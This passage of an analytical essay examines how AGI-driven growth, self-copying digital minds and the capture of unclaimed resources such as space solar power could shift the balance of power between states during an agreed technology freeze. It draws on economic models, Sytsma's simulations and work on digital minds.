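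This result depends on how easily machines can replace people, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is below 1 when producers need both capital and labour, and above 1 when they can largely do without one of them. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in a standard family of models, long-run growth is impossible below 1 without technology that makes workers more productive, while above 1 an economy can keep growing just by accumulating capital. AGI is likely to raise the elasticity above 1, but an agreement that froze technology before robots could do physical work, or that reserved essential jobs for people, would probably keep it below 1.

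### When machines can build more workers

Reproducible labour is work done by AI systems and robots, whose supply grows with investment. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) models the extreme case where a machine can replace a person at any task. Output is then AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of human workers, and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Even if A never improves, the number of machines grows exponentially, so the human contribution BL soon becomes negligible and output grows exponentially too.

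Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, writes the resulting growth rate as

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation.

Suppose a dollar of annual output takes two dollars of capital, and capital depreciates by 5 percent a year. A state that saves 30 percent of its output then grows by 10 percent a year, and one that saves 25 percent grows by 7.5 percent. The ratio between their outputs doubles in about 28 years. After a century the first state's economy is 12 times as large as the second's, although both use the same machines. On the crude rule linking output to victory, a growth gap of 1.6 points would tempt a very patient declining state into war within a century, and the gap here is 2.5 points.

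If depreciation is the same in both states, the gap in their growth rates equals the difference in their saving rates multiplied by output per unit of capital. The date of the freeze therefore matters a great deal, because the same difference in saving produces a larger gap when the frozen technology is more productive.

| Output per unit of capital | Growth if the state saves 25% | Growth if the state saves 30% | Time for the ratio to double |
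|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 1% | 69 years |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 10% | 28 years |
| 1.5 | 32.5% | 40% | 9 years |

The bottom row is roughly what follows from *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023). Using an estimate of the computation a human brain performs and the hardware costs of the time, the paper estimates that an AI system that does one person's work would cost about $15,000. It calculates that, with no technological progress, growth would exceed 30 percent a year if the economy saved about a fifth of its output. Delays of a few years in turning investment into working machines lower this result only slightly. In the top row, the state that saves 25 percent of its output stagnates while the other grows, because its saving only just replaces what wears out.

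Nobody knows which row is closest. Latham-Proença's benchmark is 18 percent growth, taken from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, but Latham-Proença admits to having no credible estimate of output per unit of capital for an economy of robots, mines, data centres and power stations. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, simulates economies in which the number of AI workers depends on the stock of computing hardware. In these simulations, autonomous AI adds an average of only 3.8 percentage points to annual growth over 20 years, compared with AI that assists people. The two inputs that best predict the size of this boost are the number of AI workers a unit of hardware can support and the share of output invested in hardware. A freeze would fix the number of workers per unit of hardware, but governments could still choose how much to invest. *A New Theory of Value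 for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which reviews the growth literature, seems right to call output paths after AGI "radically assumption-sensitive".

Where labour is reproducible, a state that saved more would also give up consumption only for a short time. In the example with growth of 10 and 7.5 percent, the high saver starts by consuming 70 percent of its output while its rival consumes 75 percent. Because its output grows faster, it overtakes its rival in consumption in less than three years. In the economy of human workers, the same extra saving eventually raises consumption by less than 1 percent. States with reproducible labour would therefore want to invest more even if they had no interest in power. If they also feared each other, they might all raise their saving rates, which would keep the ratio of their outputs stable but postpone consumption for everybody.

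More patient states also grow faster in Korinek and Suh's model, where households decide how much to save. Growth equals output per unit of capital minus depreciation minus the rate at which people discount the future, all divided by a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. With their values of 0.5, 0.10, 0.04 and 2, this gives the 18 percent. A state whose citizens discounted the future at 1 percent a year instead of 4 would grow at 19.5 percent, and the ratio of its output to that of the less patient state would double every 46 years. States that most fully adopted the patience of the long reflection might therefore outgrow the others.

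A state can grow like this without automating everything. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can make more machines, but consumer goods still require human labour. If capital's share in consumer goods is 0.3 and the stock of machines grows by 10 percent a year, consumption grows by only 3 percent. An inspector who judged growth by living standards would badly underestimate how fast such a state was building the means to make weapons.

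#### If some work still needs people

AGI can do almost all human work, but suppose people keep some essential tasks, and machines and people together produce output according to Solow's formula, where a is now the machines' share of output. Growth still ends eventually. But as a approaches 1, the exponent a/(1−a) becomes very large, so a small difference in saving leads to a large permanent difference in output.

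| Share of income going to machines | Final output ratio, saving 30% against 25% | Time for capital relative to output to move halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 69 years |
| 0.95 | 32 | 277 years |

If people keep a twentieth of income, the slower state ends up with about a thirtieth of its rival's output. Over a pause of a few centuries, that is hardly different from a gap that grows without limit. Reserving jobs for people would do little to preserve the balance of power unless those jobs were a large part of the economy.

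#### Gaps that are still opening when the freeze begins

Relative output could also shift for decades as states finished installing technology they already knew how to build. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, automation adds 16 percentage points to growth, and poorer countries receive the same boost ten years later. By the time their growth has caught up, a poorer country's income is only about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The gap then stops widening, but nothing in the model closes it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) adds that the first surge in growth depends on how much existing equipment AI can operate, and that the supply of computers and robots limits growth afterward. A country with modern factories could therefore jump ahead early in the pause. Its growth might speed up for years even if it fully complied with the freeze,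 so inspectors could not treat acceleration alone as proof of cheating.

### When energy or land runs short

An economy confined to one planet cannot keep adding machines forever. If machines need a fixed amount of energy to do a given amount of work, output stops growing once all the available energy is in use, and each state's share of that energy determines its output relative to other states. A high saving rate then no longer raises a state's output, because additional machines would have no energy to run on.

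Energy use could grow a great deal before that point. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Suppose two equal states together use all of today's energy, that energy use rises in proportion to output, and that the limit is 5,000 times today's use. If each state has a right to half of the sunlight, the one growing at 10 percent reaches its limit after 85 years, when its output is 8.4 times its rival's. The slower state catches up 28 years later, and their outputs then remain equal.

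The table compares this with the other two cases, always for states that save 30 and 25 percent and start with equal output.

| What limits growth | Ratio after 50 years | Ratio after 100 years | Ratio after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human labour | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Only the saving rate | 3.5 | 12 | about 1,800 |
| Equal, fixed shares of energy | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1 |

Equal shares of sunlight would eventually restore the balance, but the faster state would first have several decades in which it could use its strength to change the shares. If the sunlight were not divided in advance, the two states would be using all of it after about 91 years, and the faster one would be using nine-tenths. They would probably reach the limit sooner, since people would want to keep some sunlight for farms and forests.

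Resources fix the ratio less firmly if extra machinery can make up for missing energy. Trammell and Korinek expect no hard limit in the foreseeable future, noting that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income. They use a version of Solow's formula in which land takes the place of labour. If land's share stays at 5 percent, states with equal land but saving rates of 30 and 25 percent again end up with outputs that differ 32-fold. If substitution is harder, with an elasticity of 0.5, the same states' outputs differ by only 11 percent. Frozen technology makes the harder case more plausible, at least over centuries, because engineers could use only known designs to save energy or land. A period of ten thousand years also extends well past the foreseeable future that Trammell and Korinek's expectation covers.

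In Trammell and Korinek's version, with land's share at 5 percent, each percentage point of annual technological progress produces 20 points of output growth, because better technology also makes it worthwhile to accumulate more capital. During a freeze, a state that secretly improved its productivity by 0.1 percent a year would grow by 2 percent a year while every other state had stopped growing. Violations too small to notice during the boom could therefore decide the balance of power after it.

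### Why faster and faster growth favours the biggest economy

In all of these cases, a larger economy does not grow faster merely because it is larger. Davidson's argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is that after AGI it might. More output pays for more AI workers, who produce still more output and also better technology, so the growth rate itself keeps rising. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

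Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k is a constant that all countries share. Under this equation the growth rate at any moment is k times output. An economy that has doubled in size also grows twice as fast.

Suppose two countries don't trade with each other, and one is 20 percent larger and initially grows at 3.6 percent a year while the other grows at 3 percent. The larger country has 1.7 times the output of the smaller after 20 years, 3 times after 25 years, and 8 times after 27 years. Shortly before year 28, the equation gives the larger country infinite output, which is impossible, so it can only describe growth on the way to some physical limit. Davidson thinks that near the limits of technology both AI labour and physical infrastructure might double within weeks, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

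Trade weakens the argument, because if countries trade freely, the size that matters is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than 50 percent of world output to outgrow everyone else. That threshold is high but perhaps reachable. Davidson calculates that a rise like Britain's during the industrial revolution would take the United States to about 70 percent, and the United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

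A bloc above the threshold would still depend on its rivals for some goods. Every maker of advanced computer chips, for example, relies on suppliers in several countries. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of world output and could recover quickly if output was doubling every year, so it might win favourable terms just by threatening to stop trading. It could also cut its trade ties gradually.

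Members of the leading bloc have a reason to hesitate before outgrowing the others. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer a rule against anyone outgrowing anyone else. Davidson doubts that this concern would stop a single country, whose government can prevent its regions from breaking away, or a bloc with a strong common ideology. Davidson sees other countries' copying of technology as a more serious obstacle.

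#### The part that needs new technology

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth accelerates when an economy improves its designs as it adds factories and workers. Doubling the number of factories and workers should roughly double output. Because every factory can use a better design at once, improving designs as well more than doubles output. They estimate that this effect is strong enough to accelerate growth even if doubling the capital stock, with no new ideas, would raise output by only about 60 percent.

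Under a complete freeze, designs stop improving. Doubling all inputs then at most doubles output, and a large economy grows no faster than a small one with the same saving rate. The widening lead that Davidson describes disappears, along with the 50 percent threshold. The loop in which output funds more AI workers remains, because it needs only investment. States could also still seize unclaimed resources, which Davidson treats as a separate route to dominance.

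This would help small states but make the balance of power less stable. Suppose a state with 5 percent of world output saves 35 percent of its income, while the rest of the world saves 25 percent. If each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year, the small state grows 5 percentage points a year faster and matches the rest of the world's combined output after about 59 years. Under Davidson's equation, it would have fallen further behind. A freeze could therefore allow almost any disciplined government to compete for a lead that the largest bloc would otherwise win.

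Banning research programmes might not freeze technology completely. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy that accumulates both data and capital, where more data makes automation more productive. In the model, data alone has diminishing returns, but data and growing capital together can make output rise without bound in finite time. If machines improve from the records of their ordinary work, the larger economy collects more records and regains the advantage of size that Davidson describes.

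How quickly it returns depends on how much the machines learn. Suppose each doubling of output raises output per unit of capital by 1 percent. A state growing at 10 percent a year would then grow at only 11.6 percent after its economy had expanded a thousandfold. Learning this weak would matter less than a modest difference in saving, and energy might run out before it mattered. Learning ten times as strong would matter much more.

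### Simulating a lead in AGI

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), by Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, uses a model of a leading and a following bloc to test how these feedbacks might combine. Either bloc could be a single country. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as one that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance by any feasible policy. It gives the leader the resources for dominance, whether or not its government wants to dominate.

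The model tracks four gaps between the blocs. The technology gap x measures how good their AI is, the deployment gap z how widely they use it, and the hardware gap h how much computing infrastructure they have. The capital gap c covers everything else they have built. All are logarithms of ratios, so zero means parity. Together they determine the income gap:

y = 0.3c + 0.7(x + z).

Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change according to three equations:

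- dx/dt = λₓx + β × (the smaller of z and h)
- dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z − τ × (the amount by which z exceeds h, if it does)
- dh/dt = μy + λ_h h

The λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative value means the gap shrinks as the follower copies or catches up. Wider use improves technology at rate β, and better technology encourages wider use at rate ρ. Higher income pays for more hardware at rate μ. When hardware is scarce, the τ term slows deployment and h replaces z in the income equation. Capital adjusts to the gaps in technology and deployment either immediately or gradually.

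A lead can reinforce itself through three loops. In the fastest, λₓ is positive, so better AI helps the leader improve AI further. In the second, λₓ is negative, but deployment and learning reinforce each other strongly enough to outweigh the follower's catching up. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if βρ exceeds λₓλ_z. If both gaps would shrink by a fifth a year on their own, it is enough for β and ρ each to exceed 0.2. The third loop runs through income and hardware. When hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly, this loop operates if βμ exceeds λₓ(λ_h + μ). If capital adjusts slowly, the income gap usually still widens, but later.

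#### What the runs found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over a simulated 20 years, drawing each uncertain number independently and evenly from a wide range. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. β and ρ ranged from 0 to 1, because no comparable technology exists from which to estimate them. λₓ ranged from −0.30, based on how quickly research knowledge loses value, to 0.50, based on a rough estimate of how much automated AI research might speed up software progress.

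The blocs converged in about 20 percent of runs, and the length of the head start hardly changed this share. About half of all runs reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year. The share of runs reaching that gap ranged from 39 percent, with a three-month head start and slowly adjusting capital, to 62 percent, with a two-year head start and rapidly adjusting capital. In the remaining runs the gap was widening, but by year 20 the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher.

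Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 percent included self-improving technology. Of the 82 that did not, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware when they crossed the threshold, and two depended on deployment and learning alone. Deployment and learning could start a divergence, but a shortage of hardware usually limited deployment before the gap grew that large. Runs with self-improving technology took about ten years on average to reach the threshold, and the others took longer.

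These shares depend on the range chosen for λₓ, so they are not probabilities. Technology is self-improving when λₓ is positive, which was the case in about five-eighths of the runs because values were drawn evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Sytsma chose that interval to explore possibilities, so the five-eighths figure is not evidence of how likely self-improvement is. If the upper limit had been 0.10, technology would have been self-improving in only about a quarter of the runs, and convergence would have been more common.

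Separating the two groups gives a more useful comparison. A positive λₓ always violates the model's conditions for convergence, so every run that converged must have lacked self-improvement. The percentages below assume that the 4,000 draws split in the expected proportions.

| Outcome after 20 years | Runs with self-improving technology (about 2,500) | Runs without it (about 1,500) |
|---|---|---|
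| Blocs converge | 0% | 56% |
| Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | 22% | 38% |
| Gap reaches 100-fold | 78% | 5% |

Sytsma also asked what the follower could still do once the leader had five times its income. The stronger of two policy packages slows the leader's research, restricts its hardware and makes it harder to reinvest its gains. At medium strength, this package prevented a 100-fold gap in 6 percent of the affected runs with self-improving technology and in 68 percent of those without it. The other package, which limits how widely the leader's AI spreads through foreign markets, prevented the gap in fewer than 1 percent of runs with self-improving technology and about 15 percent of those without it. Acting earlier usually helped, especially where technology improved itself. Because the packages represent pressure from a rival, the results are little evidence of whether a leader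 would accept similar limits by agreement.

#### What this implies for a freeze

An effective freeze would rule out a positive λₓ. If technology could still improve through use, the right-hand column of the last table would be the closest guide, and 100-fold gaps would be rare within 20 years. If the freeze also stopped improvement through use, β would be zero. The model's conditions for convergence would then hold throughout Sytsma's ranges, and every lead would eventually disappear, as long as the follower could still copy what the leader already had.

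The model reaches this result partly because it gives both blocs the same saving rate, which rules out the most obvious way to pull ahead under a freeze. The gap of 2.5 points a year between states saving 30 and 25 percent therefore cannot arise. Sytsma does not model a freeze, a treaty, an inspector, military responses or alliances, and the parameters stay constant however wide the gap becomes. Sytsma suggests that if followers copied more eagerly the further behind they fell, runaway gaps might level off at a large but finite size.

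Twenty years is also a short time for a deliberative pause. Over a longer one, the gap could become extreme even in the runs where it stayed well below 100-fold. If one state kept gaining 30 percent on another every 20 years, its lead would exceed fiftyfold after three centuries.

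## Growing populations of digital minds

Some of the AI workers that a state builds by reinvesting its output might be digital minds with experiences or preferences. They would do the same work as other machines, so they would widen gaps in output in the same way. But they might also count as inhabitants, and a state could then grow its population about as fast as it could build computers.

### How copying changes population growth

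Raising a human worker takes about two decades. Anyone with spare hardware could copy a digital mind exactly, and the copy would have all the original's adult skills from the start. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, therefore expect digital populations to change as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as human populations would in centuries. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, considers uploads, which are computer models of particular human brains. Their population could grow as fast as factories made new brains and bodies, as long as somebody paid for them. A copy could borrow money to buy its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

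Computing capacity limits how many minds a state can run. If a state has capacity C, and one mind needs c to think at human speed, then the number N that it can run at s times human speed satisfies

N ≤ C / (c × s).

Speed appears in the formula because faster thinking takes more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's later estimate that doubling a mind's speed would take close to twice the hardware, up to well above human speed. Memory sets a separate limit, since even a very slow mind takes up storage.

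Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Hanson's example of fast human growth is the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that averaged nine children per family for a century. With 25-year generations and no early deaths, such a population would double every 11 or 12 years, about a twentieth as fast as AI chip capacity.

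A freeze on technology would slow the growth of computing capacity without stopping it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projects that capacity will grow 1.35-fold a year from better chips and 1.65-fold from making more of them. If better chips were forbidden, capacity would still double about every 17 months for as long as chip production kept expanding at that rate.

### How many AI workers the hardware could run

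The most careful current estimates come from the research organisation Epoch AI. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many AI chips could be built from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component, from 2025 through 2027, then multiply by the number of AI agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. Running day and night, these would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, matching the hours of 8 billion employees.

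These figures describe what the hardware could do if all of it ran agents, and some of it has yet to ship. Li and Bye also count hours rather than finished work. They use "agent" to mean one continuously running session of a model, which may accomplish far more or far less in an hour than a person does. Their estimate doesn't imply that an agent has interests.

Other methods give very different answers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated about 7 million digital workers in 2025, for the limited range of tasks that AI could then do. Dividing OpenAI's computing capacity by a common estimate of the human brain's computing power gives only about 100,000. The value of c is therefore very uncertain, and states negotiating a population limit might disagree about it by a large factor.

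According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10 percent. If digital populations were proportional to computing capacity, the United States would have about seven times as many digital minds as China, although China has about four times as many humans.

### How numbers could become power

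Hanson's account of wages shows why a large digital population may be less powerful than it looks. He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and agrees to another copy whenever the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. Even a few such lawyers would keep copying themselves until wages fell to about the lowest that any of them would accept. Total wealth would rise, but wealth per mind would fall. A state can spend on weapons only what is left after running its workers, so it could double its population of minds that earn only their upkeep and gain little strength.

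Such a race would also change who takes part in the reflection. Hanson expects selection to favour uploads who value life even when it is hard or short, and who make copies whenever copying is profitable. Assadi worries that competition changes competitors' values over many generations. But a generation of uploads could be as short as the time it takes to make a copy and put it to work, so the values of a state's population might shift greatly in the first decades of a pause meant for examining values.

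A growing population of digital minds could increase a state's military strength more suddenly than its economic output. The publisher's summary of Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes training one emulated worker for a job and then copying it a million times. Emulated soldiers with recent backups would have less reason to fear death, and their commanders would lose equipment in battle but keep the soldiers' experience. In 1994, Hanson doubted that any of this had clear military implications beyond cheaper labour and the dangers of a sudden transition, because it doesn't settle whether attack is easier than defence.

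Sudden shifts in power are a serious danger between rivals. Shulman and Bostrom note that an operator who deletes one digital mind can immediately replace it with a copy of another. A government could in principle replace a million digital accountants with a million copies of its best drone pilot within days. It would still need the drones, so drone production would limit mobilisation more than training would. Even so, seeing that most of a state's digital minds did peaceful work would do little to reassure a rival. Powell's condition for war depends on how far power can shift within one period, and interchangeable minds would make that shift larger.

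Copies of a digital mind could also administer conquered territory. Small countries have usually lacked enough trusted officials to govern large ones, and copying would remove that shortage. But the copies would share weaknesses as well as loyalty, so an enemy who learned to deceive one might be able to deceive them all.

Votes and shares of resources give a state influence only under rules that others accept. Goldstein and Salib observe that if every AI had a vote, whoever bought the most computing capacity would get the most votes. They are writing about elections within a country, but the same would happen among states whose agreement assigned votes by population and counted AIs. Suppose the only two parties to such an agreement have 100 million citizens each, and one adds 800 million AI copies. Its share of the votes rises from 50% to 90%, even if the copies do no work.

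Claims to resources could grow in a similar way. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which would be a strong reason to favour the digital minds when energy is scarce. They also warn that an equal basic income could quickly fall below what a human needs to survive as digital minds multiply. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* argues that they conflate one digital mind having a stronger claim than a human with many digital minds having stronger claims in total. A state that had multiplied its digital citizens would be relying on their total claim in a negotiation over energy or galaxies. Its rivals could accept that each copy matters as much as a human and still refuse to let a government enlarge its share by making more copies.

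### Why a headcount misses speed

MacAskill suggests that international norms or laws might limit how populous a country becomes. This makes some sense for humans, because they think at roughly the same speed and population is therefore a tolerable measure of their available labour. But digital minds could run at different speeds. Shulman and Bostrom expect that minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware.

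Suppose one state runs ten million minds at normal human speed and another runs one million at ten times that speed. Each supplies ten million years of thinking per calendar year and, if the hardware needed per mind rises in proportion to speed, each uses the same computing capacity. A limit of one million minds per state would force the first state to shut down nine-tenths of its population but would not affect the second. The first state could then run its remaining minds ten times faster and recover all the labour it had lost. AI 2027 forecasts a company running a million copies at 50 times human speed. A census would record them as a million workers, although they would do as much thinking as 50 million at human speed.

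A mind that runs ten times faster does the work of ten ordinary minds only when thinking speed is what limits the work. If an ordinary mind spends half its time on a job waiting for deliveries or experiments, the faster mind finishes in 55 percent of the time. It then does the work of about 1.8 ordinary minds, unless it can take on other jobs while it waits. Speed is more useful than numbers for long chains of reasoning, because a faster planner finishes sooner, while extra planners may not help if each step depends on the one before.

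Differences in size also make digital minds hard to count. Shulman and Bostrom describe possible minds ranging from insect-like ones to a single mind with more computing power than the whole human population, which a census would count as one inhabitant. They also note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. States that agreed to limit the number of digital minds would have to decide which it is, because the answer would affect the size of each state's population.

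### Old objections to a population limit

The critic who faulted MacAskill's comparison with antitrust law also predicts something like a bank run, in which people who think a country is about to reach its maximum population hurry to move there while they can. Digital minds would make the run faster, because a government could fill its quota by copying them. It could do this even without new hardware, since computers that run ten million minds at normal speed could run 100 million at a tenth of that speed if they had enough memory. An agreement that let each state keep whatever population it had on signing would reward this copying. Negotiators could remove the reward by basing each state's limit on its population at a date before anyone expected a limit. If the agreement limited computing capacity instead, states would rush to build data centres, which takes longer and gives rivals time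 to respond.

The same critic asks how anyone could enforce a maximum without atrocities when the excess comes from births. Digital minds allow gentler methods. A state whose minds need 10 percent more computing than its allowance could run them all about 9 percent slower without removing any. But some cruelty would become easier to hide. Hanson warns that a person could torture an upload without leaving physical evidence, and that pirates who stole one upload might enslave millions of copies. A headcount limit would make undeclared minds more valuable to a government, and those minds could hardly complain to inspectors, because an inspection might lead to their deletion.

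The critic's objection to the antitrust analogy, that the law restricts unfair methods and not size, is less convincing when governments can manufacture citizens. Goldstein and Salib note that human parents have little control over their children's detailed political preferences, while an AI's creator can adjust its preferences much more easily. A government that produces a hundred million loyal voters resembles a company that sets up subsidiaries, and competition law often treats a company and the subsidiaries it controls as one business. The analogy supports counting such voters together with their creator, but it doesn't justify a limit on a country's size.

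Migration would also become weaker evidence of which societies people prefer. MacAskill hoped to get this evidence from where people chose to live, and the critic feared that a population limit would destroy it by closing popular countries to newcomers. A digital mind would give up little by migrating, because it could send a copy abroad and stay at home as well.

### Limiting heads, computing or votes

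An agreement could limit the number of minds, the computing capacity that runs them, or their political weight. The table compares these limits for two states that each start with hardware for ten million minds at normal speed. State A then builds ten times as much hardware, unless the agreement forbids it, while State B adds none. Each mind has one vote unless the agreement fixes the number of votes.

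| What the agreement limits | A's labour compared with B's | A's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 times | 91% |
| Each state to 10 million minds | 10 times, by running them faster | 50% |
| Each state to its original hardware | Equal | 91%, by running 100 million minds slowly |
| Each state to half the votes | 10 times | 50% |
| Hardware and votes together | Equal | 50% |

A headcount limit has a further weakness if states may keep building computers. Hanson argued that delaying uploads would make their eventual arrival more sudden, because the hardware would be cheaper and better by then. If technology were frozen, the hardware wouldn't improve, but states could still build much more of it. A state with ten million minds and idle hardware for a billion could break the limit and increase its population a hundredfold as fast as it could copy the minds. If the agreement also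 limited hardware, the state would first have to build the extra computers.

The effect of a limit on computing depends on what the agreement measures. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw computing could support about 77 percent more agents than a year earlier. A freeze would stop the design of better chips, but a state that started with old chips could still run more agents by replacing them with the best ones permitted, while staying within a limit on raw computing. The choice of AI model matters even more. In Li and Bye's figures, the cheaper model allows between 11 and 58 times as many agents on the same hardware as the most capable models do. Checking any of this would be a separate difficulty for inspectors.

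States would also have to agree on how to divide computing capacity. Freezing it at current levels would roughly preserve the American lead of seven to one. Equal allowances would require the United States to switch off or hand over most of its hardware, and allowances in proportion to human population would give China about four times as much as the United States. China would probably reject a freeze, and the United States would probably reject the other two rules, so a computing limit may be easiest to agree on before either side knows how much digital labour will matter.

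Rules about political weight are easier to adjust. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies might have to share their voting power with the copies. Goldstein and Salib would consider denying a vote to AIs designed to do what particular people want, since their votes would only duplicate those people's. They also mention requiring some random variation in the political views of new AIs, so that nobody could mass-produce supporters. These rules would all make it harder to gain votes by buying computers, but they would not reduce the labour or the soldiers that the computers provide.

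Hanson would prefer to let uploads copy themselves freely. If voters force politicians to act, he thinks politicians should tax copying instead of forbidding it, and give the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose. Between states, a levy on computing above some threshold could pay rivals that had less of it, much as European powers once compensated one another for territorial gains. This would narrow the gap while letting growth continue. Hanson notes that, measured per mind, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He also thinks that especially heavy taxes on uploads might provoke the conflict they were meant to prevent.

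### What states would owe the minds they limit

All of these limits would be easier to defend if digital minds had no interests. *Digital Minds* raises the possibility that the kinds of system that produce consciousness will have little or no commercial value, and says it is reasonable to be highly uncertain about this. A state could exploit this uncertainty by describing its systems as machines when the agreement limits population and as citizens when it assigns votes. Unconscious digital workers would still produce weapons, so a limit meant to preserve the balance of power would have to cover them too.

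If the minds do have interests, limiting their numbers interferes with what most people would call reproductive freedom. Shulman and Bostrom hold that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on and however they came to exist. They still think some limits could be fair, and compare digital minds to humans who could turn garden debris into a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably restrict the practice. They might issue permits under a quota or require parents to post a bond for each child's needs.

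That defence works best for rules that protect the children or the welfare system. A limit adopted because a foreign government feels threatened is harder to justify, and most people would reject one on human births. The best reply is that human populations don't double in 17 months. If they did, and neighbours would probably respond with preventive war, parents might accept a limit that applied equally to everyone. They would have less reason to accept one that preserved another country's sevenfold lead.

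On a strict person-affecting view, which recognises duties only to people who already exist, refusing to create a mind wrongs no one, except perhaps an existing mind that wanted a copy of itself. Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject this view, since it would remove any reason to protect future generations from climate change. Anyone who thinks that new happy lives add value should count a population limit as a loss. If the limit ends with the pause, many of those lives would only be delayed, though a ten-thousand-year pause would delay them a long time.

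Limits on computing raise a problem even for the strict view, because more hardware can greatly lengthen the life of a mind that already exists. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human experiences a thousand years in one calendar year. A limit on the number of minds would still allow this extra life, but a limit on computing might prevent it. Computing limits are therefore harder to justify to the minds living under them, although they do more to contain a state's labour and military strength.

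Suspending minds seems better than deleting them. A suspended mind might notice nothing and could resume its life later, though it would lose touch with friends who had kept running. Deletion may deprive a mind of a very long future, and Shulman and Bostrom think this could give short-lived minds an especially strong claim to compensation or more time. Hanson expects selection to favour uploads who regard losing a recent copy as little worse than forgetting a party. That would make deletion easier to carry out, but if minds were selected for holding this view, the fact that they hold it would be weak evidence that it is true.

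Suspension is an acceptable substitute only if somebody eventually restarts the mind. The mind cannot enforce a promise to restart it while it is off, and a government that has found other uses for the hardware may prefer to break that promise. A deposit held abroad, large enough to pay for the mind's future computing, would give the promise some backing.

Governments might instead design minds that willingly accept the limits. Shulman and Bostrom consider the objection that this bypasses a mind's own will by shaping its preferences before it exists. They reply that programmers have to give it some preferences, since there may be no natural default, and that a well-designed mind might feel no inner conflict about them. This answer is reasonable within one society but less reassuring between rivals, because a government that can build minds to accept a limit can also build minds that just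 as sincerely demand a larger share of the world's energy.

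## Capturing unclaimed resources

A state can increase its share of the world's energy without negotiating if it can collect more from places nobody owns. An agreement that banned only the settlement of other stars would not prevent this, because it would leave the solar system open to the first state able to exploit it.

### What a ban on settling other stars leaves open

Some unclaimed resources are on Earth. The high seas belong to no state and cover more than two-fifths of the planet, so they receive a large part of its sunlight. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a leading country could build huge solar farms there, and that other countries would find its presence hard to challenge even if it were legally doubtful. The deep seabed holds nickel, cobalt and manganese. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea puts mining there under an international authority, but the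 United States has never joined the convention, and in April 2025 its government ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law. Deserts and other unused land already belong to states, but a rich state could buy or lease them before their owners realised what they were worth.

The useful orbits around Earth are limited, and a single American company, SpaceX, operates most of the working satellites. *Does International Space Law Permit the Prioritisation of Scientific Resource Activities* (Ünüvar, 2025) describes how scientific and commercial projects are competing for the Moon's south pole and the ice it may hold. Asteroids contain metals, and *Space Mining in Practice*, published by the European Society of International Law, cites an estimate that mining the ten most cost-effective asteroids would yield a profit of $1.5 trillion. That is little more than 1 percent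 of one year's world output, so selling asteroid metals on Earth would probably not change the balance of power.

Capturing sunlight in space could completely change the balance of power among states. Earth intercepts a fraction (R/2D)² of the Sun's output, where R is Earth's radius and D is its distance from the Sun. With R at 6,371 km and D at 150 million km, this is about 0.45 billionths. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives around two-billionths, which is too high, but the correction strengthens its argument.) A state would need only a little of the rest. If collectors in space turned a fifth of the light they received into power, an array of about 70,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of the Republic of Ireland, would supply as much as humanity uses now.

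A freeze on technology would not necessarily keep states from building such an array, because rockets and solar panels already exist. Robots that could make more panels from lunar or asteroid material would greatly speed up the work, so the pace would depend a lot on whether engineers had developed them before the freeze began.

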